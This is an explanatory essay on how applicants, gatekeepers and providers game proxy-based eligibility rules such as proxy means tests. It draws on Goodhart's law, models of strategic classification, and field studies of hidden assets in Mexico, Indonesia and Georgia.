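# Gaming of Eligibility Criteria in Public Services: How Proxies Fail Once They Are Rewarded

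## Why public services use proxies, and what Goodhart's law says about them

A government that wants to send cash to its poorest households often cannot observe what they earn, so its surveyors record what they own instead. A television, for example, counts as a sign of higher income. A family that moves its television to a neighbour's house before the surveyor visits may therefore qualify for the cash, even though it is no poorer than before.

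Economists and scholars of public administration call this kind of behaviour gaming. It can occur wherever a service uses a *proxy* to decide who gets something scarce, such as welfare payments, public housing, school places, donor organs or care for the elderly. A proxy is a trait that officials observe and record because they cannot do the same for need or merit itself.

Services rely on proxies because officials cannot see much of what determines need. An applicant knows how much the household eats, how bad the pain is, or whether a brother could lend a room, but the official does not, and asking is of limited help when the answer decides who gets paid. Markets sort people partly by price, since people who value a thing more will usually pay more for it. But a service for people without money cannot sort them by how much they offer, and most countries forbid organ sales, so price cannot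 be used to allocate organs there either. Proxies also help large services treat people consistently. A welfare office may decide thousands of applications through dozens of caseworkers, and two families in the same circumstances have a fair claim to the same answer. If each caseworker used free judgement, the answers would differ and favouritism would be easier. A fixed list of recorded traits produces one answer, and an applicant who loses can check it.

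The qualities that make a proxy attractive also make it easy to game. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) lists what designers want from a measure, including low cost, simplicity, fairness, trust and resistance to corruption, and points out that these goals conflict. Applicants may understand a simple rule well enough to manipulate it. Keeping the rule secret makes manipulation harder but also makes the rule look unfair.

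### How a proxy becomes a decision

A rule combines one or more proxies into a *score*, which may be a number of points or a rank on a waiting list. The *threshold* is the score at which eligibility, or the size of the benefit, changes abruptly. A *proxy means test*, which has all of these parts, is a formula that estimates a household's poverty from visible traits such as housing, assets and family size. Governments use it mainly where many people work informally and the tax office has no reliable record of their income.

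Statisticians start from a survey of some thousands of households in which interviewers have measured consumption in detail: food bought, food grown, rent, fuel, school fees. Consumption serves as the benchmark because it tends to swing less from month to month than income does. The same survey records traits that an interviewer can check quickly. A regression then finds the weights that best predict consumption from those traits:

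log(consumption per person) = b₀ + b₁ × television + b₂ × concrete floor + b₃ × household size + … + error

Each weight is the average difference in log consumption between households that differ in that one trait and match on the others. The error term is the part of log consumption that the traits don't account for.

The agency then drops the consumption questions, which are too slow and costly to ask everybody, and keeps the weights. Enumerators visit the applicants, or every household in a district, and record a short list of traits. A computer multiplies the answers by the weights and adds them up to predict each household's consumption. Households predicted to fall below the threshold get the benefit. An invented formula might start at 60 points, add 12 for a television and 9 for a concrete floor, and subtract 5 for each household member after the second, with households below 60 qualifying.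 A family of five with a television and a concrete floor scores 60 + 12 + 9 − 15 = 66 and gets nothing. Without the television, it scores 54 and gets the benefit.

Even when everyone answers honestly, the formula will misclassify some households because of its error term. These mistakes are called *targeting errors*. An inclusion error gives the benefit to a household the programme isn't meant to help, and an exclusion error leaves out a household it is meant to help. Wrongly excluded families have an understandable reason to game the formula.

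The weight on televisions reflects only that owning one went together with having more money in the survey, when people had nothing to gain by hiding a television. It does not imply that a television makes a household richer. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model an analyst who fits a formula to clean data and the people to whom it later applies, who alter the inputs at a known cost. They show that penalised regressions, a common family of methods that hold the weights down to avoid fitting chance patterns in the survey, are biased in this setting.

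### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a co-author of that model, and it began in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks looked for an intermediate target they could steer to control inflation. Each tended to pick the monetary aggregate (a measure of the amount of money in the economy) that had until then moved most steadily with national income. Britain changed its system in 1971, and Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984) described running the new one as troublesome. By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), his short account of the episode, reports that the breakdown seemed worst for the very aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets.

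At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart turned the observation into a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" as soon as "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". By the same account, it was a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The law is about prediction. A relationship tends to stop holding once it is used for control, for reasons the law doesn't specify. In a proxy means test, this means the weights from the survey no longer predict what applicants consume.

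The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell, who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, had probably reached a similar idea earlier. He argued that the more officials use a quantitative indicator for "social decision-making", the more it attracts "corruption pressures" and the more apt it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The indicator becomes unreliable, and the work it measures may also get worse. Campbell's evidence, which he described as mostly anecdotal, included police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. Officers left complaints off the books, or waited to record them until they had solved the crime. Burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to old burglaries, some of which they may never have committed. According to Manheim, Campbell was interested in participants who exploit a measure, and Goodhart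 in inferences that fail once the rules change.

The wording that most people now quote came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hood and Piotrowska note in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* that she was following an earlier chapter by Keith Hoskin. Her argument was about examinations, and *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)*, an essay that quotes her at length, traces it back to a Cambridge proposal of 1792 to mark all answers numerically and so identify the best candidate. Strathern complained that the more everyone expects good examination results, the less well the results separate one candidate from another. An eligibility score can likewise stop sorting applicants if nearly all of them have learned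 to come in under the threshold.

Goodhart's sentence is too strong if taken literally. The same essay reports a counterexample from the economist Noah Smith. Populations that washed their hands more had less communicable disease, and this relationship held after governments promoted hand-washing, because hand-washing prevents disease. When a measure is a cause of the goal and people respond by increasing that cause, pressure on the measure has the effect the authority wanted. Few eligibility proxies are like this. Giving up a television lowers the formula's estimate of a family's living standard far more than it lowers the living standard itself.

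### Four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart's law now refers to several mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts them into four types, by why the relationship between goal and proxy collapses when someone selects on the proxy or acts on it. The paper's examples range from wind speeds to school tests, but each type has a counterpart in public services.

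Regressional failure can occur even when nobody games the proxy. The proxy can be modelled as M = G + noise, where G is the true goal. A selective school that admits the children with the top marks in a one-day entrance test selects partly for ability and partly for luck on the day. If luck varies as much as ability, and both follow a bell curve, a child who scores 20 points above the average has an expected ability only 10 points above it. A more accurate test narrows this gap, but some gap remains unless the test has no noise.

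In extremal failure, selection reaches into a range where the relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Suppose that larger households in the survey are poorer, so the formula subtracts the same number of points for every extra member. This is a fair approximation for families of three to eight, but a poor one for larger households. The lowest scores will then include some households of fifteen, which may be extended families with several earners.

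An authority can also break the relationship by its own intervention, which Manheim and Garrabrant call causal failure. If a housing ministry replaces thatch with metal roofing in poor villages, the roofs change but incomes stay about the same. Roofing is then a much worse guide to which families are poor than it was when the statisticians ran their survey.

Adversarial failure involves other agents with their own aims. *Notes on Targeting* (2023) gives a hospital example. When a hospital has a target for emergency department waiting times, staff keep patients in ambulances to delay the start of the clock. The patients wait just as long, but the recorded figure improves.

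Some adversarial agents simply exploit a measure that the authority was using anyway. In other cases the authority supplies the motive by attaching a reward, and Manheim and Garrabrant call the result a cobra effect, after a perhaps untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In their notation the agent's new goal is the old goal plus the authority's metric:

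G(new) = G(old) + M

An eligibility rule gives this motive to everyone it covers. A family that wanted comfort and a television now also wants a low score. An agent can act on such a motive without falsifying or even changing anything. *Notes on Targeting* observes that where a target counts surgical operations, hospitals tend to do many simple ones rather than a single long and complex one. The operations are all real, and hospitals raise the count by choosing which patients to treat.

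Gaming of eligibility rules is adversarial failure, usually of the cobra kind. Regressional error still matters, because agents can exploit the gap between proxy and need. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critique of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that regressional error does not seem to be what the original law was about. Both objections are reasonable for public services. The adversarial category groups together families, clerks and hospitals, which have quite different incentives, and an examination candidate who benefits from regressional error by luck has not gamed anything.

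El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a formal result about how much damage follows from optimising a measure. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. If very large discrepancies are not especially rare, harm becomes possible. In a benefit programme, for example, most applicants might barely be able to shift their scores, while a few with good accountants could shift theirs enormously and so appear to be the neediest.

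### Gaming, fraud, honest error and real change

*Gaming* means changing a proxy to get a better decision, without a matching change in need or merit. It can be hard to identify from an office file, because fraud, error and real changes in circumstances can produce the same figure. For example, if a benefit is for people who earn less than 800 a month, an applicant who earns 900 could end up with 750 on the form in several ways. The applicant might ask the employer to pay 150 of overtime a month late, after the assessment, which is gaming and may well be legal. Leaving out a second job worth 150 is both gaming and fraud. Copying the take-home figure of 750 from the payslip instead of the gross figure is an honest error. If the employer cancels a Saturday shift worth 150, the applicant really is worse off, and the rule is working as intended.

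Fraud and gaming overlap but are not the same. A clerk who diverts payments to a private account commits fraud without changing anyone's score. Hood and Piotrowska use "gaming" more narrowly, for conduct that is not unambiguously illegal, and compare it to tax avoidance rather than tax evasion. Their classic case is a Soviet cartoon of a factory that meets its annual production target, set in tons, by making one gigantic nail. The factory has not faked its output or broken a rule. They also warn that people will disagree about whether some conduct is gaming or a legitimate way around a bad rule. For eligibility criteria, the wider sense, which covers both legal and illegal conduct, is more useful. A family that lies by hiding its television is responding to the same reward as one that avoids lying by selling it to a cousin for the month.

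*Misreporting* is gaming in which only the record changes. A *real response* is a true change in work, household, address or treatment that someone makes because the rule rewards it. Real responses are harder to judge. A worker who gives up a Saturday shift to get under an earnings limit does earn less, but could take the shift back next month, and it is arguable whether their need has risen as much as their earnings have fallen. Assessing merit raises the same difficulty. A pupil who learns mathematics while studying for an entrance test has improved, unlike one who memorises leaked answers, but a good deal of coaching lies somewhere between the two.

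### Applicants, gatekeepers and providers

Applicants want the benefit for themselves or their families, and they control what they own, what they disclose and, to some extent, how they live. Gatekeepers, who record the score, include caseworkers, teachers who mark examinations, doctors who certify a condition and local officials who list the poor. A gatekeeper with no personal stake in the benefit may still distort the record out of sympathy, under pressure from superiors or for a bribe.

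Providers deliver the service, and someone pays or judges them by a number. Hood and Piotrowska cite job-placement contractors who blur the line between new and existing jobs, and hospitals that blur the line between emergency room admission and the start of treatment. One person can hold two of these positions. A doctor who chooses a patient's treatment and also reports how urgent the case is is both provider and gatekeeper.

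The authority that wrote the rule also has an interest in the results. Goodhart argues in *Goodhart's law* that regulators often want to show that they have met the targets they set, and may not intervene when they notice someone manipulating the outcome.

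## When it pays an applicant to change a score

Gaming a rule always costs something, even if only an afternoon and a bad conscience, so an applicant has reason to do it only when the likely gain is larger. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, set out the decision with two scores. The natural score, s, is what the rule would compute if the applicant left everything alone. The shown score, t, is what the office ends up recording. Write α(t) for the chance of getting the benefit with a shown score of t, and c(t|s) for the gaming cost, which is all that it costs someone with natural score s to show t. If the benefit is worth B to the applicant, moving from s to t pays when

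B × [α(t) − α(s)] > c(t|s)

Applicants can show their natural score at no cost. If several values of t pass the test, the applicant picks the one that leaves the most after costs. Here, a higher score means a stronger claim. In a proxy means test, where low scores qualify, the same reasoning applies in the opposite direction.

In an invented example, applicants' natural scores run evenly from 0 to 100, and those at 50 or more are the deserving ones. The benefit is worth 1 to everybody and faking costs 0.02 a point, so nobody will fake more than 50 points. The authority sets the threshold at 50 and has places for all who reach it. An applicant at 40 can get the benefit by spending 0.20, and even an applicant at 5 needs to spend only 0.90. Everyone below 50 therefore fakes and everyone gets the benefit, so the test no longer separates the deserving from the rest. The fakers' costs run evenly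 from 0 to 1 and average 0.50. Since fakers are half of all applicants, the waste averages 0.25 per applicant. Dropping the test would have given the benefit to the same people without that waste.

### What raises the gain or the cost

The amount wasted depends strongly on the size of the benefit. If the benefit in the example were worth 0.5, nobody would fake more than 25 points, so only applicants with true scores between 25 and 50 would fake their scores. Half as many applicants would fake, each would spend half as much on average, and the waste would fall to a quarter of its previous level.

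Applicants further from the threshold usually need more effort or money to reach it, but how much more depends on the method. Perez-Richet and Skreta give the example of memorising increasingly difficult test problems, where each further point takes more effort than the last. With software that cheats an emissions test, most of the expense comes at the start, and a bigger lie costs little extra. A forged letter works in much the same way. If it costs the same whether it adds five points or forty, it is as tempting to an applicant far below the threshold as to one just short of it.

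The cost of faking a score includes the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty. Both may grow with the number of points faked. Suppose that each faked point adds 1 percentage point to the chance of detection, and that the fine is 0.5 plus 0.02 for every faked point. The expected fine is then 20% × 0.9 = 0.18 for faking 20 points and 40% × 1.3 = 0.52, nearly three times as much, for faking 40.

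This way of treating punishment goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, adapt that model to households applying for cash assistance in the country of Georgia. They stress that households differ in their willingness to manipulate, which officials cannot observe. Two families may have the same score and face the same fine, but only one may be willing to lie. Perez-Richet and Skreta count this reluctance as part of the gaming cost. It probably depends more on whether an applicant lies at all than on how many points the lie changes, since someone who has decided to hide one asset may not feel much worse about hiding two.

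Applicants also need some idea of where the threshold is. Suppose an applicant with a natural score of 45 knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60. Each extra point then raises the chance of passing by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.05 and costs 0.02. The applicant therefore raises the score to 60, at a total cost of 0.30. Reaching a known threshold of 50 would cost only 0.10, so mild uncertainty increases faking. If the threshold were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, each extra point would be worth only 0.01, and the applicant would leave the score alone.

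Where a score measures merit, applicants can raise it by improving or by faking. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models this choice, with neither option sure to succeed. When improvement takes little effort, applicants some way from the threshold improve, while those close to it manipulate, because a small fake is enough and is unlikely to fail. When improvement takes somewhat more effort, applicants far from the threshold don't find it worthwhile. When it takes a great deal, everyone who does anything manipulates. The paper suggests a parallel with students, saying that those who cheat typically have higher grades, but its source for this is an undated entry in an online education database.

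### Jumps and tapers

With a threshold, an applicant can gain the whole benefit by crossing a single point. If a benefit pays 200 a month to people who earn less than 800, a worker who earns 810 can give up an errand that pays 15 and gain 200 in benefit. Under a taper that withdraws 50 of benefit for every 100 earned, giving up the errand would gain the same worker only 7.50, so the worker would do better to keep it. Hiding the 15 would still bring in 7.50, but few people would risk a fine for that.

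Households in the Georgian programme responded to the size of a drop in benefit. The benefit falls in steps as the poverty score rises, and the drop at a score of 65,000 is much larger than those at lower scores. Households that think their score is wrong can ask for a new assessment, at least a year after the first. McConnell and Millán-Quijano found that about 10% of households just below 65,000 did so, and that the share was 20 percentage points higher just above it. There was no such difference at the other steps. Reassessments that the agency started, for instance after a birth or a death, were no more common just above any step than just below it.

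Families with truly mistaken scores also have more reason to complain where more money is at stake, so a request for reassessment isn't proof of gaming. But the scores were distributed smoothly across 65,000 after the first interviews, and after the reassessments they bunched on the higher-paying side of that threshold. One plausible reading is that families could not aim for the threshold until they learned which side of it they were on.

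A taper does not always end gaming, because it replaces a large motive for people near the cutoff with a small one for everyone on the slope. Whether people act on that motive depends on how hard it is to fake the first few points. If every point is more trouble to fake than it is worth, nobody fakes any, so a gentle enough slope would end the faking in the invented example, though with a drawback that belongs under the design of thresholds. If the first points take almost no effort, as when a family rounds its income down a little, everyone on the slope misstates the figure slightly.

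### Raising the threshold

An authority that expects faking can set a higher threshold. Suppose the authority in the example raises it from 50 to 100. Faking would now cost an applicant at 45 1.10, which is more than the benefit's value of 1, so that applicant gives up. An applicant at 60 would still go ahead, because the cost is only 0.80. Faking is now worthwhile only for applicants who deserve the benefit, so they all receive it and no one else does.

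Applicants waste an average of 0.25 each, as before. The costs again range from 0 to 1 and average 0.50 among those who bear them, but this time they fall on the deserving half. An applicant with a score of 51 spends 0.98 to receive 1 and is hardly better off than without the programme. With the threshold at 50, that applicant would have received the full benefit without spending anything.

Perez-Richet and Skreta find the same pattern in a more general model. In their high-cost regime, where the cost of faking is high relative to the range of deserving scores, the authority can give the benefit to all deserving applicants and no one else, but the lower scorers among them have to falsify their scores to get it. The example lies on the edge of this regime. If faking cost 0.04 a point, a threshold of 75 would be high enough, so applicants above 75 could be honest and the waste would fall to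 0.125.

All this assumes that faking is equally easy for everyone. Suppose that half the applicants, spread evenly over the scores, cannot fake because they lack the contacts or will not lie. With the threshold at 100, the deserving applicants in that half get nothing. The higher threshold now tests willingness to cheat as well as need.

### When only some applicants can fake

In the next case, the threshold is 50 again, half the people still cannot fake a score, and there are places for only half the population, which is exactly enough for the deserving. If more people qualify than there are places, a lottery allocates the places, and each person who qualifies wins one with probability p.

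Faking now buys only a chance of p, so it pays for those whose cost is below p. At 0.02 a point they will fake up to 50p points, which takes in a share 0.5p of all applicants. Only half of these are able to, leaving 0.25p. Together with the deserving half, the qualifiers make up 0.5 + 0.25p of the population. Dividing the places by the qualifiers gives

p = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25p)

This rearranges to p² + 2p − 2 = 0, and the positive solution is √3 − 1, or about 0.73. A deserving applicant who would have been certain of a place now has a 73% chance, and about 27% of the places go to undeserving applicants. Applicants with natural scores as low as 13 fake their scores.

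The lottery limits the damage a little, because each additional faker makes qualifying less valuable, which discourages applicants who would have to change their scores the most. If every undeserving applicant who could fake did so even when it wasn't worthwhile, the chance would fall to 67%. If all applicants could fake and did so whenever it was worthwhile, the chance would be 62%.

The fakers in this example all stop at exactly 50, where an alert official might notice them. In practice, many would overshoot or have noisy scores, and so end up with the same scores as honest applicants. The authority then cannot tell whether a score of 60 belongs to someone whose natural score is 60 or to someone whose natural score is 45 but who had a good adviser.

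### Muddled information

In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) develop a general theory of what an observer can learn from actions that agents can game. Each agent has a natural action, what the agent would do if nobody were judging, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily the agent can raise the action above that level. The observer sees only the resulting action. They show that as the stakes rise, the observer learns more from it about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

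A simple version appears in Frankel and Kartik (2021), *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. The authority gives each agent an allocation that rises by β for every point of the shown score x. An agent who adds b points to a natural score of η pays b²/(2mγ), where γ is the agent's own gaming ability and m is how easy the score is to manipulate in general. The first points are nearly free, and each further point costs more. The agent keeps adding points until the next one would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at b = mβγ. The shown score is therefore

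x = η + mβγ

If all agents had the same gaming ability γ, every score would rise by the same amount, so the ranking would not change and the authority could subtract the excess. Scores become less informative because γ differs between agents. Suppose that natural scores and gaming ability vary equally, that they are unrelated, and that m is 1. Natural scores then account for 80% of the variation in shown scores when β is 0.5, but only half when β is 1. Relying more heavily on a score thus makes it less informative, which is the starting point of the case for smaller weights.

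In this theory, gaming ability includes manipulation skill, the private gain from a better allocation, and willingness to cheat, as listed in Frankel and Kartik's slides for the paper (2020). A scrupulous applicant therefore has low gaming ability, and an authority that takes scores at face value will underrate their need.

This problem does not arise in some settings. If applicants differ in only one respect, and those the authority wants to favour also find it easier to raise their scores, the authority can in principle work out everyone's natural score from the one they show. The threshold of 100 worked for a similar reason, because deserving applicants had less far to go and applicants did not differ in any other way.

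A large natural experiment in Brazil complicates the theory. The ENEM, a national exam for students finishing secondary school, was at first used mainly to measure school quality. Federal universities adopted it for admissions between 2009 and 2017, at different times in different states, so similar students took the same exam with different stakes. Reyes, Riehl and Xu compared these students in *Stakes and Signals* (2024). Where the exam decided admission, the gap in average scores between private and public school students widened by roughly 10%, because the private school students did better. Intensive preparation seems to have been part of the reason, since the gains were especially large at private schools with a curriculum built around the exam.

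Yet the scores also became better predictors of whether students stayed in college and graduated. The correlations rose by roughly 10 to 30%, depending on the measure, even among students on the same degree programmes. Private school students had improved on a wide range of skills, with larger gains on those that predict success at college. The results for later earnings were inconclusive.

This is consistent with the mathematics, which concerns how much a score reveals about the natural action. But universities want to know who will do well at university, and the traits that help a student prepare for an exam, such as persistence, may help there too. Reyes and colleagues point out that Frankel and Kartik had left open whether gaming makes a signal more or less useful to the observer. Gaming is much harder to excuse when benefits are based on need, because being good at hiding a television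 is not evidence of poverty.

### The same problem in machine learning

Computer scientists study this decision under the name strategic classification. A classifier is a rule that accepts or rejects cases, usually one that a program has learned from past examples. It loses accuracy if people learn how it works and alter their data. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which named the field, opens with a school that admits children partly based on the number of books in their homes, which correlates with success at school. Parents who learn of this can fill an attic with unread books to improve their child's chance of admission.

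Hardt and colleagues describe a game in which a Jury publishes a classifier and a Contestant, after seeing it, may change the data at a known cost. The Contestant then receives +1 if accepted or −1 if rejected. Turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2, so the Contestant changes the data only if doing so costs less than 2. The Jury does well when its verdict matches what the Contestant deserved before changing anything.

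The solution is simple when each set of traits has a price and the cost of moving from one set to another is the difference between their prices. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs whatever 50 books cost. The Jury can then rank everyone by price and choose a threshold, which it raises by the amount a Contestant would be willing to spend, as in the invented example, where the threshold rises from 50 to 100. Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can learn such a threshold from labelled examples and come as close as desired to the best possible accuracy. When costs take a more general form, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. They also tested the approach on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little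 gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was somewhat wrong.

The Jury's payoff leaves out what the Contestant spends, so a threshold of 100 counts as a complete success even though deserving applicants waste 0.25. Ignoring this waste may be acceptable for spammers, but it is harder to defend for families applying for housing.

The game also assumes that the Contestant knows the classifier. Authorities often keep their rules secret to prevent this, but Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a weak defence, since rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from who gets accepted. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) examines the alternative of publishing several rules and drawing one at random, so that applicants know the odds but not which rule they will face. The best random mixture is at least as accurate as the best single rule, and sometimes more accurate.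 Concealing one fixed rule, by contrast, loses its advantage once applicants pool what they have learned.

### Applicants who misjudge, copy and learn

Hardt's Contestant fakes exactly as much as necessary, and only when it benefits from doing so. Real applicants are unlikely to be so precise. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) instead models agents with three biases known from psychology: they feel losses more than equal gains, judge results against a personal reference point, and overrate small chances. The paper cites two 2025 studies, by Ebrahimi and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues, as evidence that people's gaming differs substantially from the rational model.

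Rules that assume applicants calculate perfectly can then fail in either direction. Lv and colleagues call it over-defence when the authority raises its threshold to guard against faking that doesn't happen. In the invented example, suppose that applicants feel every cost as if it were twice as large, so they fake at most 25 points. With the threshold at 100, deserving applicants between 50 and 75, who make up half of the deserving, give up and get nothing. The right threshold for these applicants would have been 75. Under-defence is the opposite mistake, in which anxious applicants fake more than a perfect calculator would and get past a rule that allowed only for the minimum. The paper's experiments show how much such mistakes can reduce accuracy, but not how common each bias is among people who apply for public benefits, which an authority would need to know before choosing a threshold.

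Applicants may also learn what to do by watching others. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, model populations of lenders and borrowers in which successful strategies gradually spread. Lenders choose a low, medium or high threshold. Qualified borrowers decide whether to spend money on strengthening their applications, while unqualified ones either fake at a low cost or truly improve at a high one. In the basic version, lenders gradually become stricter, and qualified borrowers end up paying to meet a threshold that lenders raised because of the fakers. Something like the threshold of 100 can therefore arise even if lenders and borrowers don't calculate perfectly.

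Better detection of faking lowers these costs in the model and can lead unqualified borrowers to improve. Recourse, which means telling rejected applicants what they could change to be accepted, can do the same. With recourse, the populations may also cycle: lenders relax, faking spreads, lenders tighten again, and borrowers turn to improvement. Couto and colleagues find that lenders who update their rule faster can end up in a state where gaming by the unqualified prevails.

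Unlike these lenders, a welfare office has no competitors, so it may not drift towards strictness for the same reasons. Recourse is also harder to apply to need-based benefits. A rejected borrower who follows advice to pay off a debt becomes a better risk, but a family rejected for poverty relief would have to become poorer, or appear poorer, to follow advice on how to qualify.

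## Applicants who hide assets, change their work or move house

A family can make itself look poorer by leaving its car off a form or by giving up a registered job. Leaving out the car is misreporting, while giving up the job is a real response, which can do more harm because the family loses the wages and the state loses the tax on them. Much gaming falls between the two, and researchers often can't tell whether an applicant got rid of something or only hid it.

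### False answers about possessions

Martinelli and Parker (2009), in *Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program*, could measure false answers from applicants to an anti-poverty programme in Mexico because the programme asked them about their homes and possessions and then sent someone to visit them. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, the poverty indicators on the questionnaires included the number of people per room, the schooling of the household head, and whether the family had a vehicle, a paved floor, a refrigerator, a toilet and running water.

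According to figures that the economist Chris Blattman reproduced on his blog, 83% of recipients who had a car said they had none, as did 73% of those with a phone and 53% of those with a washing machine. If these figures cover only people who got into the programme, as the word "recipients" suggests, they leave out car owners who told the truth and were turned away. The share of car owners who hid their car would then be lower among all applicants.

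Many people also lied against their own interest by claiming to have things they lacked. This was true of 39% of those without a toilet, 32% of those without tap water and 25% of those without a concrete floor. Martinelli and Parker attribute these answers to embarrassment, and found that overstatement was common for goods linked to social status. Larger benefits made people more likely to understate what they had and less likely to overstate it.

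Although the percentages for cars are higher, false claims about toilets may have involved more people. If 30 of every 1,000 applicants own a car and 300 have no toilet, then at the Mexican rates about 25 would hide a car and 117 would claim a toilet they don't have. A poor family that invents a toilet looks better off than it is and may lose the benefit. Officials looking for cheats would not find this exclusion error. The simple model of gaming also assumes that applicants can always show their natural score without losing anything, which isn't true for someone who is ashamed of having no toilet.

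### Televisions in Indonesia

A benefit rule may also discourage families from buying a television at all or, more seriously, from buying livestock or installing a proper toilet. Similarly, when the government taxed windows as a visible sign of wealth in the 18th and 19th centuries, people in England and Scotland boarded them up.

Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, retell the story of the window tax and ask whether a modern proxy means test has similar effects. They studied Indonesia, where enumerators visit poorer households every three or four years to record what they own. A household that fully understood the formula could expect to lose about 15 in benefits for every 100 it added to its consumption. That is a substantial tax, but few households could work it out because the formula is secret and draws on 34 kinds of housing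 traits and assets.

The 2015 census covered 25 million households, about 40% of the population. Beforehand, officials held meetings in every village and urban neighbourhood to explain that the answers would help decide who received benefits. For the experiment, the government added two questions and varied them at random among the country's 34 provinces. It asked households in some provinces whether they owned a flat-screen television, and households in the rest how many rooms their home had. In a separate draw, it assigned each province a question about either active SIM cards or a modern toilet. The government had kept 26 of the 29 asset questions from the previous census unchanged, so households could reasonably expect it to ask the new ones again.

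About six months after the census, the national statistics agency asked roughly 290,000 households about all four items in a general survey that has no role in choosing beneficiaries. On average, about 11% said they owned a flat-screen television. The share was 1.7 percentage points, or 15%, lower in the provinces where the census had asked about televisions. The other three questions had no detectable effect. A year later the television gap had shrunk to 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

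Banerjee and colleagues then checked shop sales, which households could not misreport. A market research firm gave them monthly figures covering 85 to 90% of sales of flat-screen televisions of 30 inches or more. If households had really owned 15% fewer televisions after only six months, sales in those provinces would have dropped by 61%. The estimates show no drop, and rule out one of more than about 4%. At least 96% of the missing televisions were therefore ones that households owned but did not report. Phone companies' records showed no clear fall in SIM cards either, although those estimates are much less precise.

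Televisions may have stood out because owners had more to gain from hiding them. When Banerjee and colleagues rebuilt the formula with the new items included, they found that denying a television would have raised many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points. For the other items the gain was between 3.5 and 7 points. Enumerators also tend to walk through the house, where they can count the rooms and see the toilet, but a television can be hidden under a tarp. The economists call this explanation speculative.

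The government assigned the questions at random, so it is hard to explain the fall in reported televisions by anything but the census. But the experiment does not measure how many people lied on the census, because the false answers were in a different survey. It also averages over the whole population, most of whom had not received the census form, so the response among those who had may have been larger than 15%. The false answers also caused a separate problem, because the government uses the same survey to calculate poverty rates.

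The sales figures are less conclusive about poor households than about the country as a whole, because better-off people presumably buy most of the large televisions. If the poorest 40% of households bought one set in ten, a 40% fall in their purchases would reduce total sales by only 4%, and the data can't quite exclude a fall of that size.

The government also never used the added questions to select anyone, so no family could learn from experience that hiding a television helped it qualify. The charity GiveDirectly at first chose households for its cash programmes by whether they had a thatched roof. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a simple rule like this may change actual behaviour more. A family that knows it would lose the whole payment if it had a metal roof has a clear reason to wait before replacing the thatch.

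### Livestock in Georgia

The Georgian families who scored just above 65,000 knew that they had missed a higher payment. From January 2019, a household just below the threshold received 30 lari a month for each member and another 50 for each child. A household above it received only the payment for children. For two adults with two children, scoring one point over the threshold cut the monthly benefit from 220 lari to 100. The families in the study had an average income of 288 lari, or about 100 dollars, so the 120 lari at stake mattered a great deal.

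Requests for reassessment were much more common just above this threshold, and McConnell and Millán-Quijano treat them as a stand-in for attempts at gaming. They had each family's answers from every interview, so they could see what had changed by the last one. Some answers change naturally over a year or more, so they compared families who had asked for a new interview with families the agency had re-interviewed for its own reasons. Both groups had first scored between 65,000 and 70,000.

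The families who had asked were much more likely to have lost rural possessions, especially livestock. They also tended to report lower salaries and to say they occupied a different share of the house. Land, buildings and the quality of the housing did not change. An interviewer can't tell whether a family sold its cow or lent it to someone for the day, so McConnell and Millán-Quijano can't say how much of this was misreporting.

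The families who reacted to the threshold had more assets to hide than the average family in the sample, but they were not richer. They were 24% more likely to own livestock, 59% more likely to own a car or tractor, and 20% less likely to be in the top third by earned income. The formula treats livestock as a sign of wealth, but poor rural families typically own some, so they may have felt that their scores were unfair.

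Families could request another interview for free, but they lost all benefits for at least a year if the interviewer judged their information unreliable using a nine-point checklist. About 45% of requests ended with a higher payment and no sanction.

McConnell and Millán-Quijano estimate that the threshold led 403 additional households to move to a higher payment, which cost 106,150 lari a month. Extra interviews cost another 3,116 lari. Together, these costs equal about 25% of what the government had initially paid to households that scored between 65,000 and 70,000. That percentage is a share of a small base, because those households were only a small part of the programme and received little to begin with. McConnell and Millán-Quijano call the amount a conservative lower bound because it leaves out lost income tax. But it could also be too high, since some of the 403 households may have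 corrected a real mistake in their scores.

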